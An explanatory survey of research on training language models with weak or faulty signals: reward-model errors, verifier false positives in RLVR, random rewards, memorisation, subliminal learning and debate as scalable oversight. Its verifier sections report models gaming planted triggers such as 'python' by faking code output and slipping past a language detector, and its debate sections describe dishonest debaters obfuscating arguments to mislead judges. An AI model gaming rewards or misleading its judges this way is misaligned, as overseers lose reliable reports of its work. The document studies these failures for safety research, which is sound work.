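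*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty for diverging from the starting model lets true quality rise without limit. This second result doesn't cover the invented citations. Their error is light-tailed, since it is never more than 9 points, but it isn't independent of quality, because it always accompanies poor quality.

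Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found that the scores were consistent with light tails. Current reward models may therefore avoid this failure, but Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward may not, since heavy-tailed distributions are common in practice.

### Averaging several reward models

Developers often try to limit over-optimisation by averaging an ensemble of reward models. Suppose every model overrates invented citations by 9 points and also makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 3. Averaging 25 models reduces that standard deviation to 0.6 but leaves the shared 9-point error unchanged.

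Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove the corresponding result for policies, assuming bounded scores and reward models drawn independently from one training process. The gap in true reward between a policy trained on the average of n models and one trained on the process's mean reward shrinks in proportion to 1 / √n. Averaging many models therefore removes the harm if the mean reward is the true reward, but the policy still learns any bias the models share.

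This agrees with earlier experiments that Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite, in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Reward models fine-tuned from the same base model are likely to share errors. Pessimistic distillation has a similar limit, since it needs at least one reward model without the shared bias. The theorem may also require a very large ensemble when the penalty is weak, because the constant in front of 1 / √n can grow exponentially as β falls.

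### Random errors slow learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a verifier, which is a program such as a set of tests for computer code. The verifier gives a reward of 1 to responses it accepts and 0 to responses it rejects. A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects.

If the errors are random, a correct response earns a reward with probability 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong one with probability equal to the false-positive rate. The difference between these probabilities is

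J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

With a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.3, correct responses earn 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so J, the difference, is 0.5. GRPO, a common training method, samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If half are correct, the average is 0.45, with correct responses 0.25 above it and wrong ones 0.25 below. With a perfect verifier, both gaps would be 0.5. The policy still learns in the right direction, but at about half the speed. If J is 0, the reward carries no information about whether a response is correct, and if J is negative, training favours wrong responses.

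*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this for a simplified model of GRPO and tests it by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python code. The model initially solved about 12.8% of the test problems. The results after 1,410 updates were as follows.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
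| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. This may be because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores. When most responses are wrong, frequent false positives make that standard deviation much larger, which weakens the signal. At this model's starting accuracy, the signal is more than twice as strong with only false negatives as with only false positives.

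The theory predicts that any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy, but the experiment was too short to confirm this. The prediction assumes no KL penalty. With a penalty, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and noisier rewards lower its final accuracy.

### Errors that the policy learns to cause

J describes a verifier well only while its error rates stay fixed. Suppose a fifth of a policy's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts every correct answer, but also any wrong answer that contains a certain keyword. A tenth of the answers contain the keyword, and only 5% of those are correct. The false-positive rate is then 12% and J is 0.88, so we might expect fast learning. But answers with the keyword always earn a reward of 1, while other answers earn 0.22 on average. The policy learns to use the keyword every time, and unless its answers with the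 keyword improve, its accuracy falls to 5%.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 so that they could check every answer. They trained two models, which started at about 21% and 16% accuracy, with verifiers that made different errors.

| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
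| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Rewarding "Certainly" taught the models to begin with that word and then do the sum mostly as before. Once nearly every answer contained it and so earned the full reward, learning stopped. Rewarding "python" taught them to write something that looked like code and then make up its output, so they stopped doing the arithmetic.

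To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured whether, before training, answers containing a trigger were more or less accurate than average. They then trained OLMo with 51 three-word triggers. "To the result" was common and appeared in more accurate answers, and accuracy levelled off at 68%. "Reason step by" was about as common but appeared in less accurate answers. The model learned to repeat the prompt, and accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" also appeared in less accurate answers but was rarer. The model did not learn to use it, and accuracy reached 89%.

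A verifier with fewer errors can reduce accuracy more. Accepting near misses only above or only below the correct value covers half the range of accepting them on both sides, but it led to lower accuracy, especially for OLMo, probably because it pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

When "python" earned an undeserved reward only half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training was almost normal. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of research on verifier errors, attribute this to the poor accuracy of answers containing the trigger. But those answers were just as inaccurate when the trigger always worked and training collapsed. A more likely explanation is that a wrong answer with the trigger could earn only 0.5 on average, and the models soon earned more by answering correctly. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, training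 was much slower, and Qwen's accuracy fell before it recovered.

The effect of an error also depends on which model is being trained. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the error that had ruined the other models did not affect it. But when the verifier accepted near misses, this model did worse than the others, probably because it could already produce such answers.

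Policies also learn to avoid false negatives. When a verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

Using a perfect verifier on one training step in ten prevented most of the damage from "Certainly" and near misses, but preventing the collapse with "python" required using it on every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

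### How general the pattern is

Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies finds the same pattern with verifiers whose errors were not planted deliberately. Whether a policy can find and reproduce an error usually matters more than how often the error occurs at the start. For example, when an AI judge wrongly accepted generic openings, 94% of a policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors.

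There are exceptions in both directions. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4. In another study, which used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Part of that loss may come from other training settings.

Some systematic errors did little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that wrongly accept some incorrect programs. These errors inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by 0.20. They did not grow over 800 training steps, and they were tied to particular tasks, so the policy could not learn a general way to exploit them. Wrong answer keys were more harmful when they copied the model's own mistakes. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were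 wrong in this way, and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

Few defences have strong evidence behind them. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Methods that correct for known error rates have worked against random errors but failed against answer keys that copied the model's mistakes. Nobody has tested these methods against exploitable errors.

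The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Other models may behave differently. Llama 3.1 collapsed under random errors, but unlike Qwen models of similar size, it resisted learning to cheat even after researchers had trained it on examples of cheating. Some Qwen models have also improved with completely random rewards, so a rise in their accuracy is weak evidence that a verifier's signal was good.

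## Improvement that does not come from what the signal says

Researchers usually show that a weak signal works by comparing a model's accuracy before and after training on it. If accuracy rises, they infer that the signal carried information about the target. But training can bring out abilities the model already had, whatever the signal, and the model can get test questions right by recalling memorised answers. Researchers can check for this by training on random rewards. These carry no information about which answers are right (J is 0), so accuracy should not change if gains depend on the signal's information.

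### Rewards from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra pretraining in mathematics, and varied only the rule for giving rewards. They then tested the model on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, of which it had solved 49.4% before training.

| Answers that earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
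|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that matched the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers that matched a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Half of all answers, at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The format reward produced a gain of 13.8 points, less than the gain from rewarding answers at random. Someone who had tried only the format reward might have concluded that good formatting is a useful proxy for correctness.

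Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. The Qwen model's gains also shrank on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions are newer than the model's training data. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on that competition, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so if most of the answers that random rewards favour are correct, most of the penalised ones are too. The effects cancel on average, so the correctness of most rewarded answers does not explain why random rewards work.

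Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python in its answer without being able to run it. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its answers. It was right in 60.9% of those answers and in 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy to about 59.5%, accounting for a little under half of the gain.

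A prompt can bring out the same habit without any training. When Shao and colleagues made the Qwen model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while that of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that even an irrelevant prompt raised the Qwen model's accuracy by 19.4 points over its default prompt. The starting score of 49.4% was therefore far below what the model could already do. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt.

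### Clipping, model strength and memorised answers

Shao and colleagues attribute the shift towards code to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far an update can change the probability of each token. With their setting of 20%, GRPO stops reinforcing a token once its probability reaches 1.2 times the old value, and stops suppressing it at 0.8 times. Under random rewards this has the following average effect:

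- Below 0.8 times the old probability, only upward pushes remain, so the probability tends to rise.
- Between 0.8 and 1.2 times, upward and downward pushes cancel.
- Above 1.2 times, only downward pushes remain, so the probability tends to fall.

Clipping starts to push down a token with a probability of 0.02 when its probability reaches 0.024. For a token with a probability of 0.85, that threshold would be 1.02, which is impossible to reach, so clipping can only push it up. Training therefore favours whatever the model already tends to write. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, although some runs still improved by chance.

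When Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, runs without clipping often improved, while some with clipping got worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The gains without clipping are better evidence against Shao and colleagues' explanation than this calculation is, because a small correction can add up if it is consistent, even when it is much smaller than ordinary updates that cancel on average under random rewards.

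Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. Suppose n of the G answers to a question are correct. With correct rewards, the scores of the correct answers would exceed the group average by a total of n(G − n) / G. They measure the damage from random rewards as the expected loss of this advantage. With 16 answers, the damage is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are, but it is also 1.75 if only 2 are. Random rewards give the correct answers no advantage on average, however many there are. The formula can therefore explain why a strong model's accuracy fluctuates less, but not why it rises.

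Chen and colleagues' experiments show that the effect is not confined to Qwen's maths models. In one run without clipping, a Llama model distilled from a stronger reasoning model went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 updates, before training became unstable. A smaller Qwen maths model did not make similar gains. However, they note that the distilled Llama's base model and teacher both show signs of contamination, meaning that test problems had got into their training data. Memorised answers could therefore explain the Llama result.

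*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for contamination by giving models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct final answer in 53.6%. Llama3.1-8B reproduced the rest in 3.8% of cases and answered correctly in 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, the Qwen model reproduced the missing text for none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

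Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which it could not have seen before. Correct rewards, which measured how close an answer was to the exact value, produced steady improvement. Random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains, which faded as the calculations grew from five steps to ten. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. This is good evidence that the gains on MATH-500 do not carry over to new problems of this kind. But novelty is not the only difference between long arithmetic and MATH-500, and the habits that random rewards strengthen may not help with long arithmetic.

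In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorised answers inside the Qwen model. As Qwen trained on incorrect rewards, it assigned higher probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but became worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo models did not show this pattern. Yan and colleagues then halved the activity of 50 neurons in one middle layer of Qwen whenever a detector flagged a question as likely to trigger recall. Of 128 MATH-500 questions that Qwen had got wrong before training and right afterwards, it got 19 wrong again after this change. The detector flagged none of 100 LiveMathBench questions.

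Some of the gain therefore seems to depend on recall, but 109 of the 128 improvements remained. Yan and colleagues also chose their examples of memorised questions by looking for those that went from wrong to right during training, but a better choice of method could produce the same change.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, so contamination cannot explain their results. They took two snapshots of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its general pretraining and one after another 5 billion tokens of more selective data. They had each snapshot generate a set of answers and assigned random rewards to them. They then trained both snapshots on each set, 16 times.

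| Source of the answers | Snapshot trained | Accuracy before | Average gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier snapshot | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier snapshot | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later snapshot | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later snapshot | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Within each set, both snapshots learned from the same answers and rewards, so the difference in their gains must come from the snapshots themselves. The 80% figure overstates the typical result, because it comes from the best run, and the average run with those answers ended at 18%. Picking the best run requires testing on correct answers, which supply the information that the random rewards left out.

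In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems, but no run exceeded 23% without the instruction. The instruction apparently prompts some useful behaviour, which random rewards sometimes reinforce.

Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping settings and models. The explanations are compatible with one another. Memorised answers probably inflated the Qwen model's gain on MATH-500, but the OLMo results show that random rewards can sometimes help without memorisation. The evidence about clipping is conflicting. Testing the same models with and without clipping, over many runs and on new problems like those in MATH-500, would help to tell the explanations apart.

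### When weak rewards improve a model

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied rewards that carry some information but are scarce or unreliable. They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. For each run they recorded the saturation step, the first update at which the training reward came within 1% of its maximum. The following results are gains up to saturation from training on just eight maths problems.

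| Model | Saturation step | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AMC, another maths test | Gain on a science test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 18.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 12.7 | 7.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 3.9 |

The Llama model earned nearly the maximum reward after 55 updates but improved least on other problems. Rahman and colleagues conclude that it memorised the eight answers, while the Qwen models continued to learn methods that carried over to other problems. Earlier saturation did not always mean smaller gains, since the ordinary Qwen model saturated earlier than the maths version but gained slightly more on MATH-500.

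One experiment tested noisy rewards by replacing some of the correct answers in the training data with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept improving in maths and science even when 70% of the answers were wrong. Llama models did worse in those subjects once half the answers were wrong, as did Qwen models in graph puzzles. In maths, Llama's training reward followed almost the same course however many answers were wrong, which suggests that Llama learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

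Rewards based only on the model's own outputs were less reliable. Rewarding confidence eventually led to collapse in every setting, and rewarding agreement with the majority answer helped only the maths-specialised Qwen models.

Rahman and colleagues found that the best predictor of success was reasoning faithfulness, meaning that the steps in an answer support its conclusion. They used an AI judge to assess this. In maths, Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's, but the reasoning behind its correct answers was faithful much less often. In science, all the models scored high on faithfulness, and only the variety among their faithful answers distinguished the more successful ones. This correlation is based on only two model families and three subjects.

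The Qwen results also face the contamination problem, because Wu and colleagues found that Qwen models could complete many problems from MATH-500 and AMC. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.0 points on MATH-500 after training on eight graph puzzles. Shao and colleagues got almost the same gain from random rewards, though Rahman and colleagues interpret the gain from the puzzles as transfer from one subject to another.

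Their experiment on Llama3.2-3B-Base is more informative because it changes the model before reinforcement learning begins. They pretrained one copy further on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and left another unchanged. They then fine-tuned versions of both on 43,500 maths problems, using either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions.

With the extra pretraining and the reasoning traces, the model improved under all three kinds of weak reward: eight examples, 70% wrong answers and majority votes. With the same pretraining but only the final solutions, it improved modestly with the wrong answers and not at all with the other two. The traces also made its reasoning more faithful and delayed saturation. Both versions had the same pretraining and problems, so the difference comes from the traces. But the traces may have helped by teaching something other than faithful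 reasoning, such as working through a problem at greater length. Rahman and colleagues had also kept only traces that ended in a correct answer, so the model received a lot of reliable supervision before it learned from weak rewards.

### Traits passed on through numbers

Random rewards can improve a model without containing any information about the target. The reverse can also happen, when training data contain information that nobody would notice by reading them. Cloud and colleagues discovered an example in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced it with the following design:

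1. A prompt tells a teacher model that it loves a certain animal, such as wolves.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random three-digit numbers, and a filter discards any output that contains anything else.
3. A student, which is the same model without the prompt about wolves, trains on 10,000 of these continuations.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal, using 50 different prompts and 100 answers to each.

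Before training, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4%. Nief and colleagues suggest that the student learns to match the teacher's choice of digits partly by acquiring this preference. This is plausible because teacher and student have the same starting weights, so a preference for wolves should affect both models' numbers in similar ways. The numbers are therefore related to wolves for this student, although a person reading them would see no connection.

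The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them, but not when they fine-tuned the whole model. Even with LoRA, it disappeared when the addition was too small or too large. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The student that had mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time did so only 12.9% of the time without the default system prompt used in training. They found no effect for dolphins, or with Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues had also found subliminal learning in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not publish its fine-tuning procedure, so it is unclear whether the same limits apply there.

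### Separating the signal from the training

To attribute a gain to a signal, researchers need a control that removes the signal's information and leaves the rest of the training unchanged. For rewards, the control assigns them at random, as often as in the original training, with the same model, prompts and number of updates. For subliminal learning, the control trains the student on numbers from a teacher with no prompt about wolves. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random and other uninformative rewards as routine controls, along with tests on several model families.

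In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards produced a gain of 29.1 points and random rewards a gain of 21.4. Only the 7.7-point difference is evidence that information about correctness helped, although it may understate what the model learned from correct rewards. When the rewards were correct, real learning could have produced some of the improvement that random rewards produced by strengthening old habits.

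Both the control and an uncontaminated test are needed. On a contaminated benchmark, an informative reward could beat a random one only by bringing out more memorised answers. New problems can also share a superficial pattern with the training data, as they did when Anthropic's agents found shortcuts in maths and coding. Without the control, even a clean test would have made random rewards look like a useful signal for the later OLMo snapshot, which gained an average of 13.7 points from them when it trained on its own answers.

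## Debate and the weak judge's verdict

In debate, one AI system gives an answer, and a second, equally capable system helps a weak judge by arguing against that answer.

### From argument to reward

Irving and colleagues explain the game with a question about where to go on holiday:

1. Two agents see the question and state their answers. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali.
2. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali.
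3. Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks.
4. The exchange continues until one agent sees no way to change the judge's mind, or until it reaches a limit.
5. The judge picks a winner, which earns the reward.

Both agents can be copies of one model, which learns by arguing against itself. After training, users need only the opening answer.

A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, and has to trust that each agent chose its best point.

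Debate therefore needs a particular version of the assumption that the weak signal points towards the target. Between equally skilled debaters, the side with the correct answer must win more often, and its lead must grow as both sides improve. Suppose a win earns 1 point, a loss costs 1 point, and the correct side wins 60% of the time. Defending the correct answer then earns 0.2 points on average, which rises to 0.6 if training raises the win rate to 80%. But if the win rate falls to 40% because the debaters get better at misleading the judge than at exposing each other's mistakes, training rewards wrong answers.

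In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When two agents competed to choose the pixels, the classifier's accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could pick misleading pixels but could not change them, whereas a debater who argues in words can make false statements, so the judge needs some way to check them.

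### What the complexity analogy idealises

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They ask which questions this judge can settle if the agents play perfectly.

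| What the judge sees | Questions it can settle | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | Those it can solve itself | P |
| A proposed solution | Those with a solution it can check | NP |
| A solution and an objection | Those with a solution that survives every objection | Σ₂P |
| A long exchange | Those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes | PSPACE |

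Counting prime numbers shows how a long exchange helps. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2³⁰ (about a billion) and how many are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then gives the count for half of that half, and so on. After 30 halvings, one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done some additions and one test instead of a billion.

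But to say which half is wrong, Bob has to know how many primes each half contains. The theorem therefore assumes that both agents have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge's final check is always right. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only". A later theoretical paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), finds that a judge needs to inspect very few bits of a debate to reach the right verdict, even for complex tasks. This suggests that the judge's time is less of an obstacle than the need for debaters who can find each other's mistakes.

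### When neither debater can find the flaw

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, some debaters made an ambiguous statement and later claimed whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this with AI debaters, researchers would save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent could later ask the copy what it meant.

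They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument has a false conclusion and contains a few flaws. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the flaws are.

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with an argument of 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and the judge has time to check one step. If Bob knows which step is wrong, he points to it and the judge finds the flaw every time. If neither debater knows, Bob can only pick a step at random, and the judge finds the flaw one time in 100.

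A judge who accepts any argument that passes the check will then accept all the sound arguments and 99% of the flawed ones. If half of all arguments are sound, an accepted argument has a 50.3% chance of being sound, so the verdict carries almost no information. J, the difference between how often correct and wrong answers earn a reward, is only 0.01. Rejecting every argument of this sort would bring J to 0, because the sound ones would be rejected too.

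Checking more steps improves detection only slowly, since it takes 50 checks to catch half of the flawed arguments. Arguments that can survive some mistakes are much easier to judge. If an argument fails only when at least 20 of its 100 steps are wrong, ten random checks catch a failing argument about 90% of the time or more.

Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater can obfuscate. The debater keeps adding claims that are probably true if the answer is right and have about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the debater makes ten independent claims of this sort, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 1,000. At least one is almost certainly false, but nobody knows which, so the debater can still use the claims to support the wrong answer. Because a debater can learn to exploit the judge's error in this way, training can make the error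 more common.

Honest arguments can look much the same. In the physics debates, debaters had written out about 30 claims for each of two honest arguments and were less than halfway through. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even when an AI system's own reasoning is short, the version a person could check may be far too long to write out.

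Debate could still work if the honest debater can convince the judge that any flaw in its argument would be easy to find. Barnes and Christiano consider this possible in some cases, such as a proof that a large number is not prime, because checking the proof is far easier than finding the number's factors. They could not see how to do it for the physics questions. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in its 2025 research agenda that, in theory, obfuscated arguments should prevent debate from converging to approximate honesty. It listed as an open question whether such arguments arise in practice when AI systems debate.

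### Betting on probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that Bob can win without finding the flaw. Alice, the prover, states an answer, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely he thinks it is. Alice gets a small starting reward that depends on how far Bob's estimate favours her answer. Each round then goes as follows:

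1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. Together these imply a new probability for the claim.
3. Alice gains the difference between the two probabilities if she predicted its direction correctly, and loses it if she predicted the opposite. Bob's reward is the reverse.
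4. Alice chooses one subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, the judge rules on the remaining claim, and this ruling takes the place of Bob's new probabilities. Later rounds count more than earlier ones.

In the example with 100 steps and one flaw, Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be wrong. This gives every step a 99% chance of being right and the conclusion no chance. Suppose Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low. The judge finds the step correct 99 times out of 100, and she gains 0.01 each time, but she loses 0.99 the other time. Her average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0, so she gains nothing from obfuscation.

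If the argument is sound and a dishonest Bob gives the same probabilities, Alice gains 0.01 whichever step she picks. Honesty therefore pays, but in this case only slightly. Whether it pays enough depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in the subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a breakdown of a claim ρ-stable if

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Their example of a stable argument is that most studies of a drug find that it works. If two thirds of the studies do, ρ is 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study gives at most a 4% chance that the majority is wrong. For an argument with 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, and a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion almost certainly wrong.

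The main theorem says that an honest Alice can earn at least 1 / ρ^(d+1) on average, where d is the number of times the debaters break a claim down, if her argument is ρ-stable and she can answer every subclaim correctly. For any strategy Alice uses, there is also a Bob, with somewhat more computing power than she has, who can limit her average reward to

share of questions she answers correctly / ρ^(d+1) + η

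where η is a small error. Alice can therefore get close to the honest reward only by answering nearly every question correctly.

With ρ set to 4 and one breakdown, an honest Alice should earn at least 1/16, or 0.0625. The sound 100-step argument earned her only 0.01, so the protocol would reject it even though its conclusion is true. Setting ρ to 100 lowers the threshold to 0.0001, but η then has to be 625 times smaller. The bound on Bob's computation grows with 1/η², so it becomes about 390,000 times larger. The bound also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so Alice can break a claim into only a few parts at a time.

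An unstable argument can make the protocol reject a true answer, but it does not help a false one win. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the original proof, which had defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. The protocol assumes that true answers usually have stable arguments, that the prover can answer its own subclaims, and that the judge is right about the last subclaim. It no longer assumes that the opponent can find every flaw.

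UK AISI's research agenda questions the judge's reliability, because people may be systematically wrong about some topics, and a prover that chooses the subclaims could steer the debate towards those topics. The guarantee also holds only if training reaches the equilibrium the theory describes. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* points out that a debater might deliberately not refute a false argument even when it could. It also lists implementing such a protocol with existing language models as an open problem.

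### Debates about hidden and visible evidence

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about the text, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and images. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

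*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the earlier gains came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked, rather than from the judge checking arguments better. Some studies also made consultancy look worse than it is by telling the consultant which answer to defend. If the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always trusts the consultant will be right only half the time.

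Elasky and colleagues removed both advantages. A proposer wrote its own solution to a programming or visual logic problem, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. The judge saw everything and decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its solution with no critic present. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies correct and incorrect solutions.

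| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems the debaters solve alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Change from consultancy to debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
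| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to separate this explanation from others, although the difference in ability between debater and judge does not explain the results. The first two pairs have almost the same gap, 8.5 and 8.7 points, but debate clearly helped only the first. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later post by the same group, adds mathematics problems and describes the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

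Where debate helped, judges accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is more useful for training than rejecting fewer correct ones, because a policy can learn to produce wrong answers that a judge accepts.

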